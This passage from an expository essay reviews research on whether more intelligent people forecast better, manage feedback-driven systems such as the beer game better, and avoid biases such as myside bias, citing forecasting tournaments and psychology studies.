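Inflation is a better test in one respect, because everyone is trying to predict the same number. In a study of a large, representative group of Finnish men, forecast errors fell steadily as IQ rose, whether IQ was measured by verbal or numerical tests. Differences in education, income and social background didn't explain the pattern. The steady fall suggests that more intelligence keeps helping throughout the ordinary range. In follow-up tasks, people with lower scores knew less about what inflation is and tended to think of particular goods and services. They were also worse at predicting a series that keeps returning to its average.

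Only the men with above-average IQs planned to spend more when they expected higher inflation, which makes sense in economic theory because the same money will buy less later. The others had a forecast but didn't adjust their spending plans to it, so lower scores were associated with two separate problems, predicting inflation poorly and not using the prediction when choosing what to do.

### The Good Judgment Project

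Most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder for American intelligence agencies, started in 2011. Five university groups competed, including the Good Judgment Project. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012 or whether the rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt. The volunteers could answer as many as they liked and change their forecasts until a question closed.

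The volunteers' average Brier score was 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale. Someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the gap between these groups lasted for the rest of the two years. A gap caused by luck alone would not have lasted that long, so the forecasters differed in a stable skill, which differences in intelligence could help explain.

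Before each season, the volunteers took about two hours of tests. These included Raven's matrices, in which you work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. The table shows how strongly this and other measures correlated with accuracy. The correlations are negative because a lower Brier score means greater accuracy.

| | Correlation with Brier score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | −0.49 | 24% |
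| Working in a team | −0.30 | 9% |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 | 9% |
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | −0.17 | 3% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 | 1% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added up. The comparison also favors frequent updating, because questions such as one about Greek debt get easier as the deadline approaches and more news comes in. People who keep revising their forecasts therefore make more of them when the question is easy. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, updating no longer had an effect, but the link between intelligence and accuracy remained strong. Intelligence may also improve accuracy partly through effort, since people with higher Raven's scores updated slightly more often.

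The advantage of intelligence seemed to shrink with practice. Raven's scores correlated with Brier scores at −0.22 on the first 50 questions and at −0.10 on the last 50. By then the volunteers had received regular scores and seen their places on a leaderboard, so the less intelligent ones may have learned to do what the others had done from the start. But the last 50 questions were different, and they may have been less useful for distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones. If practice explains the drop, intelligence matters most on unfamiliar problems, such as predicting the effects of a council's first dam.

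### A sample of clever people

All these correlations come from a group that was well above average. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree, and 64% had some postgraduate training. They averaged 8.6 out of 12 on the Raven's matrices, compared with 7.1 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer, they averaged 2.1 out of 3, about the same as students at MIT.

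A sample like this usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is in the whole population, an effect called restriction of range. If you compared rainfall with flooding in only the wettest month of each year, you would find a weaker link than if you used every month. Rain would affect flooding just as much, but it would vary less, so other things, such as blocked drains, would account for more of the differences in flooding.

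Statisticians have a formula for estimating what the correlation would be in the wider population. If r is the correlation in the sample, and the population's standard deviation is u times the sample's, the estimate is

R = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

Suppose the volunteers' IQs had a standard deviation of 10, compared with 15 in the general population. Then u is 1.5, and the correlation of 0.23 (ignoring the sign) becomes 0.33. If their standard deviation were only 7.5, it would become 0.43. The volunteers didn't take a full IQ test, so these standard deviations are only illustrations. The formula also assumes that the same linear relationship holds for the part of the population missing from the sample. That is uncertain here because the volunteers, unlike most people, were interested enough in world politics to forecast it for two years.

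Measurement error also lowers the observed correlation. The short version of Raven's matrices had a reliability of 0.71, where 1 means no random error, and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88. Correcting for this by dividing the observed correlation of 0.23 by √(0.71 × 0.88) gives 0.29. With both corrections, and a standard deviation of 10, the true correlation in the general population would be a little over 0.4. At 0.4, the more intelligent of two people would be the better forecaster about 63% of the time, compared with 57% at 0.23.

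### Which abilities matter?

A later IARPA tournament produced almost the same uncorrected figure. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied 326 volunteers who forecast 188 questions in 2018. Their combined score on four tests of reasoning and numeracy correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers measured accuracy. Intelligence, thinking style, political knowledge, overconfidence, age, sex and education together accounted for 14% of the lasting differences between forecasters. Education contributed about twice as much as intelligence, although the two overlap. In the next season, with 547 paid recruits and fewer tests, the measures accounted for 11%.

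General intelligence tests may not measure some of the skills forecasters need. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a preprint, describes a one-hour test that includes tasks on base rates and Bayesian reasoning. Scores on both kinds of task predict forecasting accuracy even when the researchers control for general intelligence.

A base rate is how often something happens in cases of the same kind, and Bayesian reasoning combines it with new evidence. Suppose 10 in 100 coalition governments collapse within a year. Rumours of a split precede 8 of those 10 collapses, but they also circulate about 18 of the 90 governments that survive. Of the 26 governments with such rumours, 8 collapse, so the chance of a collapse after a rumour is about 31%. Someone who knows that rumours precede 80% of collapses but forgets how rare collapses are may put the chance at 80%. A person can be very good at completing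 visual patterns and still make this mistake.

The whole test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of intelligence, because the test includes real forecasting questions and so partly uses forecasting to predict forecasting. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, but a third did not. A commentary with the same title, *the forecasting proficiency test*, points out that the test identifies the worst forecasters better than the best. Perhaps people need a certain level of these abilities to forecast well, and beyond that level accuracy depends more on effort and knowledge.

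Correlations between forecasting accuracy and scores on tests such as Raven's matrices are better evidence that general intelligence improves foresight than correlations with tests that resemble forecasting. Counting sensitivity to base rates as part of intelligence would make the link look much stronger, but also less informative, because using base rates is part of forecasting well.

Intelligent people may also forecast better because they are more consistent. In Dawson's study of life expectancy, people with higher IQs made predictions with less random scatter, or noise. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports a model that splits gains in accuracy into better information, less bias and less noise. Less noise accounted for more than half of the gains from training, from teamwork and from putting the best forecasters together,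 although the researchers had expected training mainly to correct biases. A forecaster who says 60% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday, with no news in between, can improve just by being more consistent.

### Did some forecasters just wait for news?

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to teams and training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) reports that both improved accuracy. The project's researchers later reported that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year, and that people in teams were more accurate than people working alone in all four years. Because assignment was random, these effects should be easier to trust than a correlation between intelligence and accuracy.

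In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025), Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the first two years and argue that the scores reflected more than forecasting ability. According to Mellers in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, they objected that volunteers could choose which questions to forecast and when, so some may have looked better than they were by picking easy ones. When Hauenstein and colleagues controlled for such factors, the effects of teams and training on estimated ability mostly shrank or disappeared, and some reversed.

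Random assignment doesn't prevent this problem, because team members may learn from each other to wait for news or skip hard questions. In the 2015 data, team members attempted somewhat fewer questions than people working alone and spent longer on each forecast. That might satisfy a government that only wants good forecasts before a deadline, but learning to wait doesn't make someone better at predicting further ahead.

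The disagreement is still unresolved. Mellers has proposed a joint study with the critics. In *Forecasting Training Survey*, Barker, Karger and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict the results of a new experiment on training.

Himmelstein and colleagues found little sign that intelligent forecasters did better because they chose easier questions or waited for news. Intelligence correlated at 0.20 with their simplest measure of accuracy, which adjusted only for the difficulty of each question. It correlated at 0.22 and 0.21 with their two other measures, which also adjusted for how long before the outcome people had made each forecast. If waiting explained the advantage, the correlation should have fallen after this second adjustment.

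In the reanalysis, Hauenstein and colleagues found that superforecasters also differ from other people in their tendencies to answer strategically, so it is hard to tell how much of the superforecasters' record is due to ability. This makes the record weaker evidence for Sotala's view that a modestly better model can predict much further ahead.

### How much is the advantage worth?

Once forecasters have even a short track record, their past accuracy is more useful than their intelligence for choosing between them. In the 2018 tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues found that people's records on the first 20 questions to close predicted their later accuracy better than the tests did. After 80 questions, a model that combined records, tests and background accounted for 57% of the lasting differences between forecasters.

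Even a weak link between intelligence and accuracy is useful for combining the forecasts of a large group. Himmelstein and colleagues combined the forecasts of 202 people on 64 later questions. When they weighted everyone equally, the Brier score was 0.271 on the 0-to-2 scale. It improved to 0.239 when they gave more weight to people whose intelligence, thinking style and knowledge suggested they would be accurate. Weighting people by past accuracy gave similar scores, between 0.238 and 0.251.

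Almost all of these questions concern events that the forecaster can't influence, such as changes in Greece's credit rating or the inflation rate. People do have some control over their income and how long they live, but researchers asked them only what they expected to happen, not how much longer they would live if they gave up smoking or how much more they would earn in a different job.

The Good Judgment Project's conditional questions came closest to testing whether people can predict the consequences of a decision. One asked whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test before March 2014 if a United Nations committee added names to its sanctions list, and whether it would if the committee added none. Only one of these conditions could come true, so nobody could score the forecast for the other. Forecasters could also do well without knowing the effect of the decision, since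 the committee might add names because a test already looked likely. A committee member deciding how to vote would need to know whether sanctions discourage tests.

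## Do more intelligent people foresee the effects of their own interventions?

More intelligent people are, on average, better at managing systems that respond to their actions. Psychologists test this by putting people in charge of simulated towns, factories and laboratories. Across dozens of studies, the correlation between intelligence and success is about 0.43, roughly twice the uncorrected figure from the forecasting tournaments. But graduate students with years of mathematical training still make basic mistakes about very simple systems. Intelligence also seems to help less when a system's past behaviour affects what it does next.

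### The mayor of Lohhausen

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner noticed that people who write to newspapers about complicated political problems usually think they could do much better, so he had people manage similar problems in computer simulations. In his best-known study, published with three colleagues in 1983, each participant governed a small town called Lohhausen as mayor for ten simulated years. In other studies, people ran a developing country or an industrial company.

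*Complex problem solving* reports that researchers broadly agree on what makes such problems complex. The problems involve many variables that affect each other, so every intervention has side effects. The person in charge can't see all of these links. The situation keeps changing even if she does nothing, and her goals often conflict.

Dörner and his colleagues found that intelligence test scores hardly predicted how well participants governed. The psychologist Joachim Funke points out that Lohhausen was also an experiment, in which the researchers varied participants' training. He writes that people often overlooked this because the effects of training were much less striking than the low correlations with intelligence.

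In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner described the mistakes people typically made in these simulations. They ignored side effects. For example, a mayor might raise rents to balance the budget without considering that the factory's workers could leave. They also extended trends in straight lines. If a town of 1,000 people grows by 10% a year, a straight line through the first year's growth predicts 2,000 people after ten years, but there will be about 2,600. And when a measure seemed to do nothing because its effects were delayed, they over-corrected by trying a stronger one, and then both took effect.

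Dörner (1990) argued that people in complex situations must do many different things, each in a way that suits the moment. For instance, someone short of time should plan differently, not just spend less time on it. An intelligence test made up of separate puzzles gives little indication of whether a person can do this.

### One town, one score

The correlations may also be low because the scores measured skill poorly. A mayor who governs one town once gets only one result, and a lucky guess or an early mistake can affect every later year. The same person might do much better or much worse in a second town.

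The formula used in the previous section to correct a correlation for measurement error also shows how such error can hide a correlation. Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at running towns is 0.5, but the score for that skill has a reliability of only 0.2. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.22. In a study of 50 people, a correlation that weak would fail the usual test of statistical significance about two times in three.

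Later researchers got more reliable scores by giving each person many small simulations instead of one large one. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and problem solving was 0.43, which means that the more intelligent of two people will manage a simulated system better about 64% of the time. The newest problem-solving tasks gave the strongest correlations, while the choice of intelligence measure made no significant difference.

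*System structure and cognitive ability as predictors of performance in dynamic system*, by Hundertmark, Holt and colleagues, suggests how much of this could be due to low reliability. They gave 127 university students a short version of Raven's matrices and several control tasks. The combined score on the two easiest tasks had a reliability of 0.42 and correlated with the Raven's score at 0.33. Correcting for the unreliability of the control score raises the correlation to 0.51. If the students had done ten such tasks instead of two, the reliability should have been about 0.78 and the observed correlation about 0.45. The paper also cites Danner and others, who used a more complicated simulation and estimated a correlation of 0.86 after correcting for measurement error.

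A corrected correlation estimates how closely intelligence is related to a person's average result over a great many attempts. A council that builds one dam gets one attempt, so the smaller, uncorrected correlation is a better guide to how much its members' intelligence will help. Lohhausen's scoring measured skill poorly, but the result of a single decision in real government is often a poor measure of skill too.

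### What the small tasks leave out

The small simulations also differ from Lohhausen in ways unrelated to reliability. The simplest have only a few variables and no element of chance, and doubling an input doubles its effect. According to *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, researchers often rejected complex simulations as measures of intelligence because it was hard to get reliable scores that agreed well enough with ordinary intelligence tests. If researchers prefer tasks that agree with intelligence tests, the correlation between the two will be high partly because of that preference.

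Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, criticise the claim that a set of small tasks is a more valid measure than the classic simulations. They think small tasks are useful for studying particular aspects of problem solving but have limited value for measuring the ability to solve complex problems. On the other side of the dispute, Greiff and Martin (2014), in *What you see is what you (don't) get*, distinguish that ability from the tests used to measure it. A simple test might still capture an ability that people use in complicated situations, much as an eye chart can identify people who shouldn't drive. To find out, we would need to see how well the scores predict success in situations like Lohhausen.

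Hundertmark and colleagues tested what happens when a small task includes one of the missing features, a variable that feeds back on itself. Their students added invented substances with names like "Dilarin" to simulated cell cultures. They had 90 seconds to explore each system, and then had to bring a reading to a target and keep it there for 20 turns. In the simplest task, apart from a little random noise,

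reading = input − 2.

A student who wants a reading of 6 sets the input to 8 and leaves it there. A second task used a slightly different equation:

reading = 2 × input − previous reading.

Suppose the last reading was 4 and the target is again 6. If the student keeps the input at 6, the readings will alternate between 8 and 4. To hold the reading at 6, she has to set the input to 5 for one turn, which gives a reading of 6, and then keep it at 6. The right input depends on the last reading, so she can't find it by trying each setting once and noting the result.

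The students were on target in 69% of turns in the first task and 27% in the second. The second task was about as hard as one with no feedback but twice as many inputs and outputs, where they were on target in 24% of turns.

Feedback also weakened the link with ability. The correlation with Raven's scores was 0.33 in the first task and 0.17 in the second. For the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers, it fell from 0.45 to 0.16. Scores in the second task were less reliable, but the correlations still fell after correcting for reliability, from 0.51 to 0.32 for Raven's matrices and from 0.69 to 0.30 for the reflection test. The evidence of a drop is stronger for the reflection test, since the drop for Raven's matrices was statistically significant only after this correction.

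Hundertmark and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that people can reason only about what they know. Someone who hasn't noticed that the last reading matters can't calculate the right input, however good she is at reasoning. Two earlier experiments support this. Goode and Beckmann varied how much they told participants about a system's structure, and intelligence was more closely related to success when people knew more. The difference wasn't statistically significant in their small first study, but it was in a larger one by Goode. The students in Hundertmark's experiment also had very little time, and the more intelligent ones might have regained their advantage if they had had longer to explore.

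### The level in a bathtub

People can sometimes reach a target by adjusting an input and watching what happens, without being able to predict the effects of their adjustments. Other researchers have tested prediction alone, using simple systems whose whole structure participants can see. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000, *Bathtub Dynamics*) showed graduate students at an elite university a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub would change. Fewer than half did so correctly.

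Suppose a bath contains 50 litres and the drain lets out 8 litres a minute while someone adjusts the tap.

| Minute | Litres in | Litres out | Change | Litres in the bath at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | +2 | 52 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | +6 | 58 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | +4 | 62 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 61 |

The tap runs fastest in minute 2, but the bath is fullest at the end of minute 4, because the water keeps rising as long as more comes in than goes out. Turning the tap down in minute 3 only makes the level rise more slowly. Someone who expects the level to rise and fall with the flow from the tap will think the danger of a flood has passed when 5 litres are still to come.

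Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave a similar problem to 173 graduate students, mostly from MIT. All of them had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They saw a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left. But only 44% could say when the store was fullest, which was when the lines for entering and leaving crossed, and 31% could say when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the number of people entering most exceeded the number leaving.

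Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total will follow the same pattern as the flows that feed it. In another experiment, they asked 282 students to draw how the number of people in the store would change, and 46% drew the wrong shape. Of those, 71% copied the shape of the inflow or the net flow.

The same mistake matters for climate policy. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If emissions are 10 units a year and removal is 5, cutting emissions by 30% still adds 2 units to the air each year. Most adults in earlier experiments thought concentrations would follow the same pattern as emissions.

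Simplifying the problem hardly helped. Students did no better with 12 minutes of data than with 30, or with a table instead of a graph. Undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon did about as badly on versions about a bathtub or two cars as on the one about a store. The researchers told a third group, at George Mason University, that they could leave early if they got everything right, but on their first attempt only 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest. Another group had to write down how many people would be in a store after each of five minutes if it started empty and 10 people entered and 5 left every minute. Nearly half got it wrong, most of them by writing 5 every time.

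Cronin and colleagues conclude that limited mental capacity doesn't cause the mistake, but they tested this by making the problems easier, not by measuring anyone's intelligence. More intelligent people may well do better. In the original data, 44% of the MIT group found when the total was highest, compared with 28% of the Carnegie Mellon undergraduates. The MIT students were also older and many had advanced degrees, so the gap could be due to education. The experiments do show that being clever and good at mathematics is not enough to prevent the mistake.

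### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from MIT, players manage a stock that responds to their orders weeks later. In Sterman (1987), *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, teams of four ran a chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player received an order from the next player down the chain, supplied what they could and decided how much beer to order from the player above or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer took at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer cost a dollar. The players couldn't discuss their plans, and only the retailer saw what the public was buying.

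Customers bought 4 cases a week at first, then 8 from the fifth week on. As each player responded to the orders of the one below, this small rise grew into a large swing in orders. Factory orders climbed from 4 cases a week to an average peak of 32, an increase seven times as large as that in customer demand. On average, players' backlogs reached 35 cases, and a few weeks later they had as many as 40 unsold cases.

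The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a computer that followed a simple ordering rule with the same information. The comparison is slightly unfair to the players, because Sterman chose the rule's settings by trying them out on the same game, which the players couldn't do. But the rule isn't necessarily the best possible strategy. Sterman also dropped 37 of the 48 teams for bookkeeping errors, which the worst performers were a little more likely to make, so the 11 teams he kept were probably better than average. Their 44 members included doctoral students and senior executives.

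Most players forgot about beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman estimates that they took account of only about a third of it. One factory manager ordered two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of it arrived. That added up to twice what was needed, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another factory manager received orders that swung more widely but allowed for all the beer on its way, and that factory's own orders swung less than the ones it received.

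After the game, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a steep rise to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases, followed by a collapse. They blamed fickle customers for swings that they and their teammates had created, and many said they would have done better with more accurate demand forecasts. Sterman argues that even a perfect forecast wouldn't help a manager who ignores the beer already on its way. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, ran a version in which everyone knew how likely each level of demand was, and the swings still appeared. So a person can know what demand to expect and still be unable to predict the results of her own orders.

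Sterman suggests that markets such as commercial construction are unstable partly because each firm knows little about what its competitors are already building. He doesn't believe that real managers forget what they have ordered. If he is right, a more intelligent manager would still lack the information she needs.

### Learning how the system works

Delay, feedback and accumulation make it harder to connect an action with its effect. A result may come long after its cause, when other actions have intervened. It may depend on what the system was already doing, or a total may keep rising while its inflow falls. People learn from ordinary experience to look for a cause that resembles its effect and comes shortly before it, which works for hammering a nail but not for managing a system with these features, such as a brewery.

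Someone who knows the structure can often manage with very little calculation. The rule that far outperformed the beer game players is essentially to order what you expect to sell, plus whatever you are short of, minus what is already on its way. A player of ordinary intelligence who had learned this rule would probably beat a brilliant one who hadn't. Hundertmark and colleagues report that in some simulations of realistic situations, prior knowledge accounts for a large share of the differences in performance. Intelligence may help people acquire that knowledge, but only if they have the opportunity to learn it.

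Prompt feedback provides part of that opportunity, but people improve slowly if they learn only that they are wrong. When the George Mason students could keep correcting their answers, the share who had found when the store was fullest rose from 16% on the first attempt to 28% on the second and 81% by the sixth. The rest never found it, even with an hour to try. The beer players saw the results of their orders every week, but they blamed the customers, so more of the same practice might only have convinced them that they needed better forecasts.

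A town council gets much worse feedback than either group. If a dam encourages families to build on the flood plain, the number of houses at risk will grow for decades, even if building slows down. By the time a flood shows how many there are, the councillors who voted for the dam may have left office, and their successors can blame the damage on heavy rain rather than on the dam.

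## Do more intelligent people make better decisions?

A councillor who has correctly predicted what a dam will do can still choose badly. She also has to recognize that leaving the lowest streets where they are is itself a decision, look for evidence against the option she prefers, weigh a small chance of disaster against a definite expense, and act on her conclusion. The Finnish men with below-average IQs who predicted inflation failed at the last step, because their spending plans didn't follow their forecasts.

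More intelligent people make fewer errors with probabilities and fewer expensive mistakes with loans, but they are hardly any better at judging evidence fairly when they care about the conclusion.

Psychologists call the whole set of skills for making good decisions rationality. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes a rational person as someone whose beliefs match the world and whose actions are the best means to her goals. Intelligence contributes to rationality, but so do thinking dispositions, such as a habit of gathering information before making up one's mind.

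In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is 5 cents. Almost any adult can do this arithmetic, so people who get it wrong usually didn't notice that they needed to.

### Errors with and without a warning

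The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West ran seven studies to test which reasoning errors are less common among more intelligent people. Many classic errors were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to their abstract, which is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009). These errors include the framing effect, in which describing the same results as gains or as losses changes people's choices; anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it; and the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a project because they have already spent money on it.

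In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found four errors that more intelligent people did tend to avoid. One is probability matching. If a light shows green 70% of the time and red 30% of the time, at random, someone who always guesses green will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses green 70% of the time and red the rest will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Another is denominator neglect, such as preferring a lottery with 8 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10.

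The third is belief bias, in which knowledge about the world interferes with logical reasoning. "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things" sounds right because the conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The fourth, matching bias, affects how people look for evidence against a rule. In one task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Many people turn over the A and the 4 instead, because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers.

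Stanovich's explanation is that intelligence helps when something warns people to set their first reaction aside. Logic puzzles often come with instructions to ignore whether the statements are true, and more intelligent people are better at following them. Many of the other studies gave no such warning, because each participant saw only one version of the problem. For example, one group might read that a flood scheme will save 200 of 600 houses, and another that 400 of the 600 will flood. An intelligent person who saw both descriptions would notice that they are equivalent and answer consistently, but if she saw only one, she would have no reason to think about the other. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article by members of Stanovich's group, reports that several classic errors are "quite independent of intelligence" in studies designed this way. In real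 decisions, too, people usually see only one description of the problem.

However, later research has linked intelligence to some of the errors listed as unrelated to it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 404 American and Canadian adults on six errors, again showing each person only one version. People with higher ability showed less belief bias, anchoring and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). They did not show less self-serving bias, nor were they less prone to the conjunction fallacy (rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts) or the halo effect (letting one good quality improve one's opinion of the others). *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* cites a study in which intelligence was the only significant predictor of resistance to framing.

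Stanovich and West mostly tested university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, and this may have hidden some weak links. Stanovich and Toplak say that almost every bias was related to intelligence in their group's earliest studies. So for most of the classic errors, the link is probably real but weak, and easy to miss when nothing warns people about the error.

### Myside bias

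The clearest exception is myside bias, the tendency to look for, judge and test evidence in ways that favour one's existing opinions. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak conclude in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) that this bias has very little relation to intelligence.

In one experiment, some participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. (The real statistic was about the Explorer.) Participants of above-average intelligence were just as biased as the rest. In other studies, the same researchers compared people's views on 15 policy questions, and the more intelligent half was no less biased on any of them.

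The psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments on a disputed question. More intelligent people listed more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less closely related to how many they listed against their own position. A more intelligent councillor who wants a dam may therefore argue better for it without finding any more of its faults.

Stanovich and Toplak think the explanation lies in the kind of belief involved. Myside bias concerns convictions that can't be settled by looking up a fact and that people may have an emotional stake in, such as the view that Americans spend too much on health care. Someone who thinks health care is the second-largest item in the American federal budget, by contrast, can look it up and will usually accept the answer. A person who is very biased about one conviction is not especially likely to be biased about another, so the strength of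 the bias depends more on the conviction than on who holds it. That would explain why intelligence doesn't predict the bias.

Even open-mindedness doesn't seem to predict who avoids myside bias, which open-minded thinking is supposed to prevent. Stanovich and Toplak measure actively open-minded thinking by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Scores on an earlier version of their questionnaire were related to all 20 parts of the group's test of rational thinking, and predicted performance on 17 of them even after the researchers allowed for cognitive ability. But the scores don't predict myside bias. Results from other researchers are less uniform, and *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes the evidence on analytic thinking and scientific literacy as contradictory.

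Some of what counts as bias in these experiments may also be reasonable. A councillor who has read 20 sound studies showing that dams reduce flooding is right to check the twenty-first more carefully if it shows the opposite. Stanovich and Toplak accept that favouring one's existing view can be rational in many circumstances. This defence is weaker for the car experiment, where both groups were given the same statistic, although some Americans may have thought that Germany should decide what to allow on its own roads.

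### Does skill with numbers make political bias worse?

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013) that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their politics. The researchers tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults and then showed them the results of an invented experiment, which for some participants was a trial of a skin cream.

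| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't use it (107 out of 128). The cream seems to work because 223 is by far the largest of the four numbers. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it didn't.

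More numerate people did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban question, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and highly numerate people were 45 points more likely. Kahan and colleagues inferred that numerate people work through the numbers only when they dislike the answer that first seems right.

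Part of that pattern could arise without any extra bias. People who can't do the sums will tend to get the question wrong whichever answer they prefer, so politics has less room to affect their answers. The result has also been hard to reproduce. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021), which used methods fixed in advance, found much weaker support for the idea than the original study did. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) later reported *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. So it is doubtful that numeracy makes political bias worse, but these studies give little reason to think that it protects people from bias either.

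### The bias blind spot

People who think they are impartial have little reason to check their reasoning. Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Mandel and colleagues described various biases to 653 adults and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they and the average respondent showed each one. The mean rating was 4.2 for themselves and 4.7 for the average respondent. In a second experiment, with the 404 adults mentioned above, the means were 4.4 and 4.8.

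More intelligent people had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. West, Stanovich and a colleague had found a similar link in 2012, which the *New Yorker* reported under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the 2012 paper says nearly the opposite about biases in general, most of which are less common in people of higher ability. The more able participants did, however, see a larger gap between themselves and others.

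More intelligent people might rate themselves as less biased than others because they are. Mandel and colleagues compared people's ratings with their actual errors on six biases. A larger blind spot, meaning a larger gap between how biased people rated others and themselves, went with a smaller bias for only one of the six, the halo effect.

The blind spot may also come partly from how researchers measure it. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias before they rate how biased the average person is, so a high rating mostly agrees with what they have just read and isn't much of an error. In both experiments, about three-quarters of participants rated other people above the middle of the scale, while their ratings of themselves varied more. Even if the blind spot is real, it is only weakly correlated with intelligence (0.20).

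### Is rationality a separate ability?

This evidence could mean that intelligence and rationality are separate abilities, so that a very intelligent person may be quite irrational, or that they overlap heavily and myside bias is a rare exception. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, measured intelligence and rationality in 331 people with a wide range of ability. Their tests of rationality were the four-card task, the conjunction fallacy and two tests of whether people ignore base rates.

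The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54, which implies that the more intelligent of two people will also be the more rational about 68% of the time. But intelligence accounts for only 29% of the variance in rationality. Measurement error can't explain much of the rest, because the researchers calculated the correlation from what the tests in each group had in common, which removes most of the random error in individual tests.

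This is evidence of a substantial overlap between intelligence and the narrow range of rational thinking that the four tests cover. Each test is a puzzle with a correct answer, much like an intelligence test question, and none measures myside bias. A broader set of tests would probably show a weaker link.

Studies of decision-making competence give more support to the idea that intelligence and good decision-making are partly separate. *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) tested skills such as resisting framing, ignoring sunk costs and judging how much one knows. People with lower scores reported more misfortunes that better decisions might have prevented. Burgoyne and colleagues note that competence predicted these misfortunes even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar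 problems. Other studies have linked low competence to delinquency in adolescents and bankruptcy in adults.

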